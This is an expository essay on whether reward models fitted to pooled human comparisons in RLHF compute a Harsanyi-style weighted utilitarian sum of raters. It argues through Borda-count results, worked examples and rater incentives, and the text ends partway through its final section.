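# Whether pooled reward modeling implements a weighted utilitarian sum of raters

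## What would it mean for a reward model to be a weighted sum of its raters?

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to an AI system's response. To train a language model with one, developers ask people, called raters, to judge sample responses, fit the reward model to those judgments, and then adjust the language model until its responses earn higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters often disagree; one may like a blunt answer that another finds rude. Developers usually put all the judgments into one dataset and fit one function to it, without using any information about who made each judgment. The result is called a pooled reward model.

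Fitting one reward model to people who disagree combines their preferences, even if nobody chose a rule for doing so. The utilitarian rule is to measure how much each person gains or loses and add up the results. The economist John Harsanyi gave this rule its best-known mathematical support in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He showed that, under a few conditions on rational preference, a group's utility function has to be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. Researchers in AI alignment now cite the theorem to explain what a reward model for many people should compute, but it doesn't establish whether the reward models developers actually fit are such sums.

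### From comparisons to a trained policy

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. A rater reads a prompt and two responses, then picks the better response. If raters rank several responses, developers often break the ranking into pairs. Each entry in the dataset then contains a prompt, the winning response and the losing response.

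To turn choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a utility u, and a rater picks response a over response b with probability

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in utility. If the difference is 0, the rater picks each response 50% of the time. The rater picks the better response 73% of the time if the difference is 1, and 95% if it is 3. At 10, the rater picks the worse response about once in 22,000 tries. The model assumes a fixed amount of randomness in these choices, called choice noise, so this noise sets the unit of utility.

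Developers then look for the scoring function r that makes the recorded choices most probable, which is the method of maximum likelihood. In practice they minimise the sum, over all comparisons, of

log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))).

A function that scores the winner 2 points above the loser adds 0.13 to the total for that comparison, while one that scores the winner 2 points below adds 2.13. The total depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

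If all raters share one utility function and choose as the model assumes, enough data will recover that function, up to the constant. When raters differ, the dataset holds contradictory labels for the same pair, and the fitted scores match the overall label frequencies as closely as possible. Halpern and colleagues point out that this assumes raters are interchangeable and their conflicting labels are noisy observations of a common truth.

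The last step trains the language model itself. For any prompt, the model has some probability of producing each possible response, and this assignment of probabilities is its policy. Developers look for the policy that maximises

expected score − (1/β) × KL(new policy, starting policy).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the starting one, and β sets how strongly training favors high scores. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(β × score), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

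If we ignore the penalty, training ranks policies only by their expected score. Each policy is a lottery over responses, so this ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single function. Harsanyi's theorem is about rankings of this kind.

### What Harsanyi proved

A lottery is a set of outcomes with stated probabilities. Suppose a rater likes an excellent answer best, a plain correct answer less, and a harmful answer least. She can choose between the plain answer for certain and a lottery that yields the excellent answer with probability p and the harmful one otherwise. If she is indifferent at p = 0.9, then the plain answer has a value of 0.9 on a scale where the harmful answer is 0 and the excellent answer is 1. A scale on which a person ranks lotteries by their expected value is called a von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility.

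A person has such a scale if her preferences satisfy a few axioms, which *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) restates for artificial agents. Her preferences must not contradict one another or form cycles. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison must not reverse it. A small enough change in the probabilities must not overturn a strict preference. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, so multiplying all her utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change how she ranks lotteries.

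Applied to raters, the theorem has four assumptions:

1. Every rater has vNM preferences over lotteries.
2. The aggregate, meaning the single ranking that stands for the group, also has vNM preferences.
3. Everyone uses the same probabilities, the aggregate included.
4. The Pareto condition holds: if every rater prefers one lottery to another, the aggregate prefers it too.

It follows that the aggregate utility of any outcome x is

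U(x) = c + w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

where each u is one rater's vNM utility, each w is a fixed weight and c is a constant. An aggregate that looks only at the worst-off rater, or gives a bonus for equality, breaks at least one of the assumptions. Pitis stresses that the weights are the same whatever the state of the world and whatever the policy.

Versions of the theorem differ in the fourth assumption. Harsanyi's own version, according to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, assumed only that the aggregate is indifferent whenever every rater is. Pitis keeps this version because it allows negative weights, which let the aggregate go against a sociopath when everybody else is indifferent. *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* gives the stronger versions. If the aggregate must rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every rater does,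 no weight is negative. If it must also strictly prefer the first lottery whenever at least one rater does and no rater prefers the second, every weight is positive. A utilitarian sum in the ordinary sense requires at least that no weight be negative.

The assumption of shared probabilities is easy to overlook. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, cite Mongin's result from the 1990s that when people may hold different beliefs about the world, an aggregate cannot in general both satisfy the Pareto condition and maximise expected utility. Pitis avoids this by imposing one distribution on everybody, for instance that of the agent doing the aggregating. With a language model, the policy fixes the probability of each response, which solves part of the problem. But two raters may still disagree about a piece of medical advice only because one of them expects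 it to work.

Harsanyi's theorem also does not determine the weights, as Peitler and Schlag note, and they add axioms that do. A weight has no meaning until someone fixes the scale of the utility it multiplies, because multiplying one rater's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves the sum unchanged. Harsanyi favoured equal weights because he thought an impartial judge should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone. The resulting sum is average utility, which still depends on how each person's utility is scaled. Peitler and Schlag scale it so that each person's worst alternative gets 0 and their best gets 1. "Worst" and "best" can refer to the options currently available or to all conceivable ones, and Peitler and Schlag derive a rule for each case.

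Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected to calling Harsanyi's result utilitarian. They argued that he had perhaps shown overall good to be a sum of vNM utilities, but had not connected vNM utility with well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to supply one. Both sides accept that the theorem is about vNM utilities and does not support summing anything else, and for reward models this matters more than who is right about well-being.

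*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the use of Harsanyi's theorem in AI to Critch and Russell (2017) and Demski (2018). It resists applying the theorem to elicited preferences, because the theorem most naturally fits preferences about one's own welfare, while raters typically judge whether a response is helpful or harmless. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to justify weighted sums, and *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses it to justify average utility as what a reward model should learn. The last two papers also criticise ordinary pooled training, so they use Harsanyi to argue for changing the procedure rather than to defend it.

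### Three tests

A pooled reward model is a weighted sum in Harsanyi's sense only if it passes three tests, on utilities, weights and unanimity.

The utility test concerns what goes into the sum. Each rater's contribution has to be her vNM utility, the number by which she would rank lotteries. The utility in the Bradley–Terry model comes from somewhere else, namely from how consistently she picks one response over another. Suppose she picks the version without a typo 999 times in 1,000, which is a gap of almost 7 units, and the version without a dangerous dosage error only 95 times in 100, because the error is hard to spot. That is a gap of 3. Her willingness to gamble would surely put the two gaps the other way round. Aouad and colleagues concede in a footnote that their utilities are over definite outcomes, while the theorem's are over lotteries. (People also violate the vNM axioms, which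 is a further difficulty.)

The weights test requires the raters' relative weights to stay constant. If one rater counts twice as much as another when the responses concern cooking, she must also count twice as much when they concern politics, and the ratio must not change because developers added a candidate response or collected more comparisons of one kind. The theorem requires constancy across responses but not across ways of sampling, since a different sample could in principle produce a weighted sum with different weights. Requiring both is still reasonable, because if the weights depended on the sampling plan, the reward model would partly reflect a decision about data collection.

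One of Peitler and Schlag's rules would fail this test by design. It rescales everyone's utility to the menu of available options, so the effective weights change when the menu does. Peitler and Schlag defend this as a sensible use of context. The rule suits a planner who faces one menu at a time, but developers fit a reward model on some responses and then apply it to others that no rater has compared.

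The Pareto test requires scores to respect unanimous preferences over lotteries, which is a much stronger demand than respecting them over single responses. Suppose Ann's vNM utilities for three responses are 10, 0 and 4, and Ben's are 0, 10 and 4. They disagree about every pair of responses, so a scoring function that puts the third on top overrides no unanimous preference among single responses. But both prefer a coin flip between the first two, with an expected utility of 5 for each rater, to the third, with a utility of 4. The scoring function ranks that coin flip below the third response, so it violates their shared preference. No weighted sum of their utilities with non-negative weights could produce that ranking.

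Given the theorem's other assumptions, an aggregate that passes the Pareto test is a sum with fixed weights, and a sum with non-negative weights passes the Pareto test. The two tests are still worth running separately, because finding a Pareto violation doesn't require estimating any weights. A single unanimous preference that the scores reverse is enough to refute the claim.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that Harsanyi's conclusion holds approximately when its assumptions nearly hold. A reward model that violated the Pareto condition only slightly could still be close to a weighted sum, so the size of any violation matters too.

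### Seventy percent against thirty

Aouad and colleagues give an example in which raters compare option 1 with option 0, whose utility is zero for everyone. A majority mildly prefers option 1 and a minority strongly opposes it. Suppose 70% of raters prefer option 1 by 1 unit of utility and the other 30% prefer option 0 by 10 units. Everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the same choice noise.

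| Raters | Share | Utility of option 1 | Chance of picking option 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70% | +1 | 73.1% |
| Minority | 30% | −10 | 0.005% |
| All, averaged | 100% | −2.3 | 51.2% |

Option 1's average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, well below option 0's. But option 1 wins 51.2% of the pooled comparisons (0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.00005). A pooled reward model therefore scores option 1 about 0.05 above option 0, because the logistic function of that difference is 51.2%.

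The reversal comes from the shape of the logistic function. A rater who opposes an option by 10 units rejects it almost every time, so stronger opposition can hardly lower the probability of choosing it. If the minority's opposition rises from 10 to 100, the average drops to −29.3, but the fitted reward stays at about +0.05. The pooled fit therefore still favours option 1, and, as Aouad and colleagues remark, the loss to the population has no upper limit.

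Training can magnify the effect of a score as small as +0.05. If the starting policy gives each option an even chance, the trained policy picks option 1 in 51% of cases with β at 1, 62% with β at 10, and 99% with β at 100. A policy trained on the average utility of −2.3 would pick option 1 in 9% of cases with β at 1, and almost never with β at 10 or 100.

How bad this is depends on how the raters' utilities are scaled. The figure of −2.3 comes from counting one unit of the minority's utility the same as one unit of the majority's, which Aouad and colleagues do by assuming that all raters have the same choice noise. Under Peitler and Schlag's menu-based rule, if these two options are the whole menu, each rater's better option counts 1 and the worse one 0. Option 1 then wins by 0.7 to 0.3, so the pooled reward model ranks the options correctly by that rule.

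That verdict is hard to accept when the stakes are lopsided. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from Pearce in which four children would get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000 and a fifth would die. A headcount favours the extra toy. To see what is wrong with the headcount, one has to compare the gain of a toy with other possible outcomes, such as one of the first four children dying. Comparisons between option 0 and option 1 alone don't provide that information.

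If the raters' utilities are in comparable units, the example refutes the claim that a pooled reward model always ranks options by average utility. It does not refute the broader claim that the model ranks them by some weighted sum. If the majority gets 91.3% of the total weight and the minority 8.7%, the weighted sum of +1 and −10 is about +0.05, which matches the fitted reward. Each majority rater then counts about four and a half times as much as each minority rater. But such weights exist for any score between −10 and +1, so finding them doesn't show that the broader claim is true. The Pareto test can't refute it here either, because the two groups disagree about the two options and therefore about every lottery over them. Testing the claim requires at least three options, so that one set of weights has to account for all the scores at once. The fitted scores then rank the options by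 Borda count, which is an option's average probability of beating the other options in the comparison set.

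## What does a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons compute?

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a pooled reward model ranks responses by Borda count even when its raters want different things. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) turned this theorem into an exact equation for the fitted scores. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended it to a training method that has no separate reward model. Halpern and colleagues start their survey's analysis of RLHF from the theorem.

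The theorem is about hidden context, which is anything that affects a comparison but isn't in the reward model's input. In pooled data, this includes the rater's identity and the standard she was applying. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count her random errors. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, some labels mark the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, and the reward model's input doesn't state which standard was used. The prompts can still reveal it, because most of those in the harmlessness part are attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. To remove this clue, Siththaranjan and colleagues relabelled a random half of the data by the opposite standard for their experiments.

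The paper's opening example is a company's chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of the customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Because the company trains the chatbot on everyone's feedback, it mentions the grant less often, which helps most customers a little but greatly harms the few who need the money.

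### Matching the number of wins

In a sports league where every team plays every other team equally often, we could rank the teams by counting wins, or by fitting a Bradley–Terry strength to each team. The two tables come out in the same order. Pooled reward modeling works like this league, with responses as the teams and raters' choices as the matches. For any two responses a and b, the theorem is that

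r(a) > r(b) exactly when BC(a) > BC(b),

where r is the fitted score and BC is the Borda count. The raters' choices need not follow any single Bradley–Terry model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options and raters who always pick the option they value more:

| Share of raters | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
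| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

Option a beats b in 60% of comparisons and beats c in 60%, while b beats c in 90%. The Borda counts are therefore 60% for a, 65% for b and 25% for c. With c's score set to 0, the fitted scores are about 1.03 for a and 1.17 for b. The model ranks b first, although a has more than twice b's average utility and a majority prefers a to each of the other options.

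The proof has three steps. Take one pair first. Write σ for the logistic function, p for the share of comparisons that a wins against b, and d for a's score minus b's. The average loss on this pair is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)),

and its slope, as d increases, is σ(d) − p. That is the win rate the model predicts minus the win rate in the data. If the model predicts too few wins for a, raising a's score lowers the loss.

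Now take all the pairs that include a. Changing a's score affects every one of them, so at the best fit their slopes must cancel out. This gives

sum over c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over c of p(a, c).

The fit therefore gets each option's total wins right, though it may get individual pairs wrong. In the example it gets all three pairs wrong:

| Pair | First option's wins in the data | Wins the model predicts |
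|---|---|---|
| a against b | 60% | 46.4% |
| a against c | 60% | 73.6% |
| b against c | 90% | 76.4% |

But a's two win rates add up to 120% in both columns. The totals for b (130%) and c (50%) match as well.

Developers often regularise the model by adding a penalty of (λ/2) × r(a)² for each option. Without the penalty, the score of an option that never loses would grow without limit. With it, each option's observed wins equal its predicted wins plus λ × r(a). Procaccia and colleagues prove that the regularised scores are the solution to these equations.

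The last step compares two options. Let every option also play one match against itself, which it wins half the time. This adds ½ to both sides of each equation and lets us write the predicted side as one function for all options:

G(t) = λt + sum over all c of σ(t − r(c)).

An option's observed total is then G at that option's score. Since G always rises with t, options with higher scores have higher totals of observed wins. Dividing the totals by the number of opponents gives the Borda counts without changing the order, which proves the theorem.

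Both halves of the argument use properties of the logistic curve. With another curve, such as one based on the normal distribution, the slope in the first step is no longer the difference between predicted and observed wins, so the totals need not match. The last step needs a curve that never goes flat. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) replaces the logistic function with a curve that may have flat stretches, so options with different scores can have the same predicted wins. In that case, it recommends ranking directly by Borda count.

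### What the theorem assumes

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, pairs sampled uniformly at random, and a separate, freely adjustable score for every option. The first assumption can be relaxed. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), a paper on ranking AI models by users' votes, proves the same result for a finite number of votes, if every pair gets the same number. A fit to a small dataset of this kind therefore follows the Borda counts in that dataset. Developers need more data only to make those counts resemble those of the whole rater population.

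The other two assumptions are more problematic. If developers collect more comparisons of some pairs than of others, the fitted ranking can differ from the uniform Borda ranking. And a real reward model is a neural network, so changing the score of one response also changes the scores of others.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the order of the scores. This matters for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the language model's probabilities to fit the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that the factor by which DPO raises or lowers a response's probability follows the Borda order. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, overstates this by describing the factor as proportional to the Borda count. In the three-option example, option b's Borda count is 2.6 times c's, but training multiplies b's probability by 3.2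 times as much as c's if β is 1, and by over 100,000 times as much if β is 10.

The mathematics is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the condition that predicted wins equal observed wins to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *Fraction-like rates from preferential voting* (2010) derives the same equations from ranked ballots by requiring each candidate's average rank in the model to equal its average rank in the vote. In *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014), Rajkumar and Agarwal showed that a version of Borda count and a Bradley–Terry fit both converge to an optimal ranking under a noise condition weaker than the Bradley–Terry model. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite this result as a precedent and add hidden context, which raises the question of whose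 preferences the ranking reflects.

### Each rater contributes a percentile

A Borda count averages over raters and over opponents, and we can take the two averages in either order. Start with one rater who makes no random errors. The share of opponents that option a beats in her comparisons is the share of options she values less than a. This is a's percentile in her own ranking. Averaging over raters then gives the identity that Siththaranjan and colleagues prove:

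BC(a) = E[F(u(a))].

Here u(a) is one rater's utility for option a, and F(x) is the share of options that rater values below x, with ties counting half. E is the average over raters. Average utility is the same expression without F, E[u(a)].

Siththaranjan and colleagues count each option as one of its own opponents and give it half a win for that comparison. If we leave that comparison out, percentiles run from 0 for a rater's last choice to 1 for her first, and the order of the options stays the same. In the three-option example, the 60% group gives a, b and c percentiles of 1, 0.5 and 0. The 30% group gives them 0, 1 and 0.5, and the 10% group gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. The averages across all raters are the Borda counts of 60%, 65% and 25%.

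Option b wins because Borda count measures the strength of a preference by the number of options ranked between the two being compared. Raters in the largest group prefer a to b by 7 units of utility, but this counts as only half a point each because they rank no option between a and b. Raters in the 30% group prefer b to a by only 3 units, but this counts as a full point each because they rank c in between. So c affects the contest between a and b even though hardly anyone likes c best.

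The pooled reward therefore orders options by an equally weighted sum of raters' percentiles. With three options, a rater's percentiles can be her vNM utilities only if she is indifferent between her second choice and a coin flip between her first and last. If the utilities in the table are vNM utilities, the 60% group would much prefer the coin flip, because they value b at 0.125 on a scale from 0 for c to 1 for a.

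Rescaling the raters' utilities doesn't make the pooled reward model agree with the utilitarian sum in this example. Peitler and Schlag's menu-based rule sets each rater's worst available option to 0 and her best to 1, and keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between options. The resulting averages are 0.6 for a, 0.425 for b and 0.3 for c. Option a wins on the original utilities, on the rescaled ones and by majority vote, but the pooled reward model still ranks b first.

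If raters make random errors, a rater's contribution is her average probability of picking the option over each of the others. Unlike the percentile, this average gives a narrow preference less weight than an overwhelming one. But her contribution still can't exceed 1, however much she cares.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem in a simulation whose options were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, every rater's utility for an option was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters valued an option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero. Average utility therefore equals the number throughout, but the Borda count falls sharply at 0.8 because half the raters rank everything from that point upwards last. The option at 1 has the highest average utility, but by the percentile formula its Borda count only equals that of the option at 0.45. The fitted scores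 closely followed the Borda count and departed from average utility.

If a rater's utilities over the options roughly follow a bell curve, F is S-shaped, so differences near the top and bottom of her scale count for less than equal differences in the middle. The low-income students in the Pell Grant example lose out for this reason. But giving less weight to extreme utilities is not always a fault. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and percentiles at least prevent one rater from outweighing everybody else by having enormous utilities.

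Pooled comparisons limit which other voting rules developers could apply to the same data. Scoring rules award points for each place in a rater's ranking, and Borda count is the scoring rule with equal steps, such as 2, 1 and 0. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it is the only scoring rule whose outcome can be worked out from pairwise win rates. Suppose one rater ranks three options b, a, c and another ranks them c, a, b. Every pair splits one to one, as it would if the rankings were a, b, c and c, b, a. A rule that awards 3, 1 and 0 points gives option a 2 points in the first case and 3 in the second, even though the pooled comparisons are identical. Borda count gives a 2 points in both cases. Developers could still use rules that count majority victories, since win rates determine those, but such rules also ignore the strength of preferences.

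### Short, medium and long summaries

Shirali and colleagues apply the theorem to a language model that writes summaries. A third of the raters strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Each cell in the table lists the values for short, medium and long summaries, in that order. The percentiles assume that raters make no random errors.

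| Rater type | Utilities | Percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0, 1, 4 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Prefers short | 4, 1, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| Prefers medium | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 1, 0.25 |
| Average | 1.33, 1, 1.33 | 0.42, 0.67, 0.42 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count. Raters who prefer long summaries to medium ones do so by 3 units of utility, which counts as half a point against medium, while those who prefer medium to long do so by only 1 unit, which counts as three quarters of a point for medium.

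The fitted score for medium summaries is 0.69 higher than for the other two lengths. If the starting policy makes the three lengths equally likely, training on the pooled reward raises the share of medium summaries to 50% with β at 1 and to 99.8% with β at 10. Training on average utility would lower it to 26% with β at 1 and to 2% with β at 10.

Shirali and colleagues assume Bradley–Terry raters, for whom the result is much closer. Medium beats each rival in only 50.3% of comparisons, and its fitted score is 0.013 higher. If we double the choice noise, medium's win rate falls to 47.6% and it drops to last place, where average utility also ranks it. More noise helps here because the logistic function is nearly linear around zero. When choices are noisy, a difference of 3 units changes the win rate by nearly three times as much as a difference of 1, so the comparisons carry some information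 about strength of preference, while a consistent rater's choices carry almost none. The pooled ranking of these summaries therefore depends on how noisy the raters' choices are, even when their preferences stay the same.

Whether it is wrong to favour medium summaries depends on how we compare utilities across raters. Shirali and colleagues take the utilities at face value, so the third group cares less about length. If we instead rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, medium averages 0.5 and the others 0.33, so the pooled reward model ranks the right summary first. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, and note the classic criticism that this rewards blandness. A medium-length summary is a tolerable compromise, but the same tendency could favour a vague answer over two clear ones that each have devoted supporters.

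Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in opinion data. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four possible answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Shirali and colleagues grouped the respondents by political leaning and estimated each group's utilities from its answers. Borda count ranked the third answer highest, though it was only the second or third choice of each group. Average utility favoured the fourth answer, which was the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of people with no stated leaning. This is weak evidence about reward models, because the respondents were predicting their own purchases rather than judging which answer an AI system should give. The utilities also come from a model of choice, and Shirali and colleagues selected the question themselves,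 although they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

### Why a rater might misreport

Voting theorists have long known that Borda count can reward voters for misstating their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have the same incentive.

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a diagnosis, and raters compare a blunt answer, a gentle answer and an off-topic one. Sixty percent of the raters rank the blunt answer first and the gentle one second, and the other 40% reverse these two. All of them rank the off-topic answer last. The table gives the Borda counts if all raters are honest, if only the minority misreports, and if both groups misreport.

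| Answer | All honest | Minority misreports | Both misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Off-topic | 0% | 20% | 50% |

With honest labels, the blunt answer wins. The minority can change this by claiming to prefer the off-topic answer to the blunt one, while still comparing the blunt and gentle answers honestly. The gentle answer's Borda count stays the same, but the blunt answer now loses 40% of its comparisons with the off-topic answer, which is enough to put the gentle answer first.

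The majority can respond by claiming to prefer the off-topic answer to the gentle one. The blunt answer then wins again, and the off-topic answer comes second. The reward model has fitted the labels correctly, but it now scores the off-topic answer above the gentle one, even though every rater prefers the gentle one.

Replacing Borda count wouldn't stop raters from misreporting their preferences to influence the result. If developers asked raters for utilities and added them up, raters could exaggerate. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any rule for picking a single winner from rankings of three or more options can be manipulated, unless one voter dictates the result or some option can never win.

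Siththaranjan and colleagues derive the incentive from voting theory but do not measure whether raters act on it. To act on it, a rater would have to guess which responses were close rivals and care how the trained model behaves. A contractor labelling responses for a product she never uses probably has little reason to try. Users who rate a chatbot they rely on every day have more reason, and so does an organised group that wants the chatbot to take its side.

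## Is the pooled reward a weighted sum with weights nobody chose?

A Borda count adds up percentiles rather than the utilities summed in Harsanyi's theorem. The two sums can still rank responses in the same order, and some set of weights might make them match exactly. The pooled reward would then be a weighted sum in Harsanyi's sense, with weights that no developer chose.

### When the order matches average utility

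Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled reward ranks options by average utility under certain conditions on how raters disagree. A rater's deviation on an option is her utility for it minus the average utility across raters. The theorem requires deviations to be independent and identically distributed across options, so raters must disagree to the same extent about every option, and a rater's deviation on one option must not help predict her deviation on another. A technical condition also rules out odd distributions in which a small lead in average utility changes nobody's choice.

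To see why this works, treat a rater's random errors as part of her deviations. Option a beats option b whenever a's lead in average utility outweighs any deviation in b's favour. Since deviations follow the same distribution for every option, the chance of this is the same rising function H of the lead for every pair, with H(0) = ½. So

BC(a) = average over c of H(ū(a) − ū(c)),

where ū is average utility. An option with a higher average does at least as well against every opponent, which gives it a higher Borda count. If the deviations follow the Gumbel distribution, H is the logistic function itself, and the fitted scores equal the average utilities up to a constant.

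These conditions fit random error better than differences in taste. A rater who likes one blunt answer more than other people do will probably like other blunt answers more too, so her deviations aren't independent. Raters also agree far more about some responses, such as gibberish, than about others. In the Pell Grant example, low-income students deviate greatly on the response that mentions the grant and hardly at all on the rest.

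Without these conditions, the two rankings still tend to agree if raters differ only a little. Shirali and colleagues show this with a Taylor expansion. For a given pair, let d be one rater's difference in utility between the two options, d̄ its average over raters, and Var(d) its variance. The share of comparisons that the first option wins is then

E[σ(d)] ≈ σ(d̄) + ½ σ''(d̄) Var(d).

A reward equal to average utility would predict σ(d̄), so the variance term is the main error. The factor σ'' measures how the logistic curve bends. It has the opposite sign to d̄ and is zero when d̄ is zero, so disagreement pulls win rates towards 50%.

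If half the raters prefer an option by 0.5 and the other half by 1.5, the average lead is 1 and the variance is 0.25. Average utility predicts a win rate of 73.1%, but the true rate is 72.0%, which the expansion also gives. The expansion is useless when disagreements are large. In the example of a 70% majority and a strongly opposed 30% minority, it gives a win rate of 95%, but the true rate is 51%.

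Even symmetric disagreement can reverse a ranking. Suppose all raters value option c at 0 and option b at 1, while half value option a at −0.8 and half at 3.2. Option a has the highest average, 1.2. Bradley–Terry raters would compare the options as follows.

| Pair | Average lead | First option's wins |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 0.2 | 52.1% |
| a against c | 1.2 | 63.5% |
| b against c | 1.0 | 73.1% |

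The first option in each row has both the higher average and most of the wins. But a's two win rates add up to 115.6% and b's to 121.0%, so the pooled reward model ranks b first. Option a loses because raters disagree about it. If their utilities for a were 0.7 and 1.7, its average would be the same, but it would come first. Disagreement raises the score of an option with a low average.

Results from Shirali and colleagues give a rough idea of how often the rankings differ. They relabelled the HH-RLHF dataset as if three types of rater had judged it, one preferring long responses, one short and one medium. A pooled reward model built on Meta's Llama-3-8B language model agreed with average utility on 89.6% of the test pairs, while DPO agreed on only 67.4%.

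Aouad and colleagues simulated 200 people by prompting a language model with real people's survey answers. The pooled reward ordered about 12% of pairs differently from average utility, and 18% after they multiplied the variance of the simulated people's deviations by 12. So pooling may often give nearly the right order. But the raters in both experiments were artificial, and their utilities followed formulas that the researchers had chosen or fitted. Counting wrongly ordered pairs also doesn't measure how much anyone loses from those errors.

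### A good fit proves little

Developers might hope to detect trouble by checking whether the Bradley–Terry model fits their data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the condition for an exact fit. One Bradley–Terry model reproduces all the win rates if and only if each option x can be assigned a positive number h(x) such that the odds of a beating b are h(a)/h(b). The odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must then equal the odds of a over c.

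In the example above, the odds of a over b are 1.09 and those of b over c are 2.72. Under a single Bradley–Terry model, the odds of a over c would be the product of these, 2.96, but they are actually 1.74. No single model therefore fits the pooled comparisons, although every rater follows one. Shirali and colleagues prove that mixtures of Bradley–Terry models don't in general reduce to a single model. Pukdee and colleagues show that when an exact fit is impossible, training minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted win rates, weighting each pair by how often raters compared it.

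A poor fit can therefore reveal a problem, such as differences between raters, but a perfect fit doesn't show that the scores are average utilities, because the condition concerns only the pooled win rates. With only two options, the model fits any win rate strictly between 0 and 100%, including the one in the 70/30 example.

Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way to guarantee a perfect fit. Developers can draw the winning responses from a "good" generator and, independently, the losing ones from a "bad" generator. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good generator to its probability under the bad one. This score requires no raters, so it need not be a sum of their utilities.

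### Weights that fall as confidence rises

Under stronger assumptions, Aouad and colleagues show that the pooled reward really is a weighted sum. They describe each response x by a list of numbers f(x), called features, which could come from the last hidden layer of a language model. A rater's utility is linear in these features:

u(x) = v · f(x),

where v lists how much she values each feature and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Let X be the difference in features between the two responses in a comparison. Aouad and colleagues assume that X follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution centered on zero.

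The fitted reward is also linear, with its own list v̂. At the best fit, predicted and observed choices must balance for every feature:

E[σ(X · v̂) X] = E[σ(X · v) X].

The average on the right runs over raters as well as pairs. Stein's lemma, a standard fact about Gaussian variables, states that E[g(X · v) X] = E[g′(X · v)] Σv for a smooth function g, where Σ is the covariance matrix of X. Applying the lemma to both sides and cancelling Σ shows that v̂ is proportional to

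E[w(v) v], where w(v) = E[σ′(X · v)].

The outer average is over raters, and the average inside w is over pairs. The derivative σ′ equals σ(1 − σ), the variance of a yes-or-no choice with probability σ. A rater's weight w is therefore the variance of her choice on each pair, averaged over pairs. It is 0.25 for someone who picks at random and close to 0 for someone who almost always makes the same choice when shown the same pair.

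The weights are positive and the same for every response, so in this setting the pooled reward respects unanimous preferences, including those over lotteries if the utilities are vNM utilities. This is the best case for reading the pooled reward as Harsanyi's sum, but the weighting favours indecisive raters. If a rater's strength is the standard deviation of her utility difference across pairs, then her pull on the fitted reward is her strength times her weight.

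| Strength | Weight | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.249 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.393 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.399 |

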